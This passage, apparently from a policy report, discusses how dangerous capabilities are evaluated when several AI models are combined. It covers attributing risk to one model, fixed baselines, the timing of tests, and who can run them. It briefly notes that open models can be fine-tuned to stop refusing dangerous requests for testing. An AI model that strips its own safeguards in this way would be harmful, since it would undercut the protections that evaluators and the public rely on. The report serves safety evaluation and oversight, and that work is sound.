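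It is harder to tell how much of a panel's danger comes from a new model. If the panel was already dangerous, a test of the whole panel will give an alarming result even if the new model contributed nothing. In that case, its developer could withhold the model without making the panel any safer. Some evaluators therefore compare the new model with what people can already use.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) takes this approach with an open model from Meta. In the biology and chemistry tests, the model performed at or below the level of other open models with similar capabilities, including Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. The report cautions that giving models high-quality tools may hide differences between them that would appear in other settings. An ensemble could also hide differences between models if a strong aggregator compensated for a weak proposer.

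*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation and consistent testing protocols across models among the conditions for a valid assessment. These two conditions can conflict, because the panel that elicits the most from one model may not suit another.

Google DeepMind considers other companies' models at a later stage, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk, and it may take this into account. The comparison does not change the measurement of the model's capabilities.

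### Comparing a model with others and adding it to them

Comparing models one at a time does not measure what a new model adds to a combination. Suppose that, on 100 tasks, the best existing model solves 60 and a new model solves 55, including 15 that the existing model cannot solve. A user who can check the answers could solve 75 tasks with both models, but comparing the two scores suggests that the new model adds nothing. An evaluator can detect the gain by testing the best panel with and without the new model, as in the replacement test for ensemble members.

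That test answers the objection about attribution, but it has a weakness when many companies release models. If ten new models each add two points to the best available ensemble, they raise its score by 20 points in total, yet every developer can fairly say that its own model made little difference.

A fixed baseline avoids this gradual drift. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so another company's 2026 model does not make the threshold harder to reach. In a mixed panel, however, the other companies' models would supply much of the improvement over 2021, and an evaluator using this test would credit all of it to the model under assessment. The evaluator therefore needs the panel's score against a fixed baseline to judge the overall danger, and the change in that score when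 the new model is added to judge one developer's contribution.

### Who could run the tests

Developers can buy access to one another's models, but this allows only an incomplete test. A developer can use a version of its own model with few safeguards, and the EU Code says evaluators should have access to one, but a competitor's closed model will normally still refuse dangerous requests. Testing a panel that includes the competitor's model therefore shows roughly what an ordinary user could do, but understates what someone who got past the refusals could do. Open models are easier to include because the evaluator can fine-tune them to stop refusing.

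It is also hard for a developer to decide when to test. Google DeepMind's framework requires a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment and again when a later version is materially more capable, but another company's release could make an ensemble stronger without any change to Google's model. Google DeepMind says it may test more often if rapid progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, and that it learns from monitoring after release. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers who monitor how others use and modify a model, and respond to what they find, may need smaller buffers and less exhaustive elicitation beforehand. Responding is much harder once a developer has published a model's weights.

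A government institute may be better able to test mixed ensembles because it can have access to several companies' models at once. For example, Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute a version of Mythos Preview to evaluate, and the institute included it alongside OpenAI's models in its study of inference compute.
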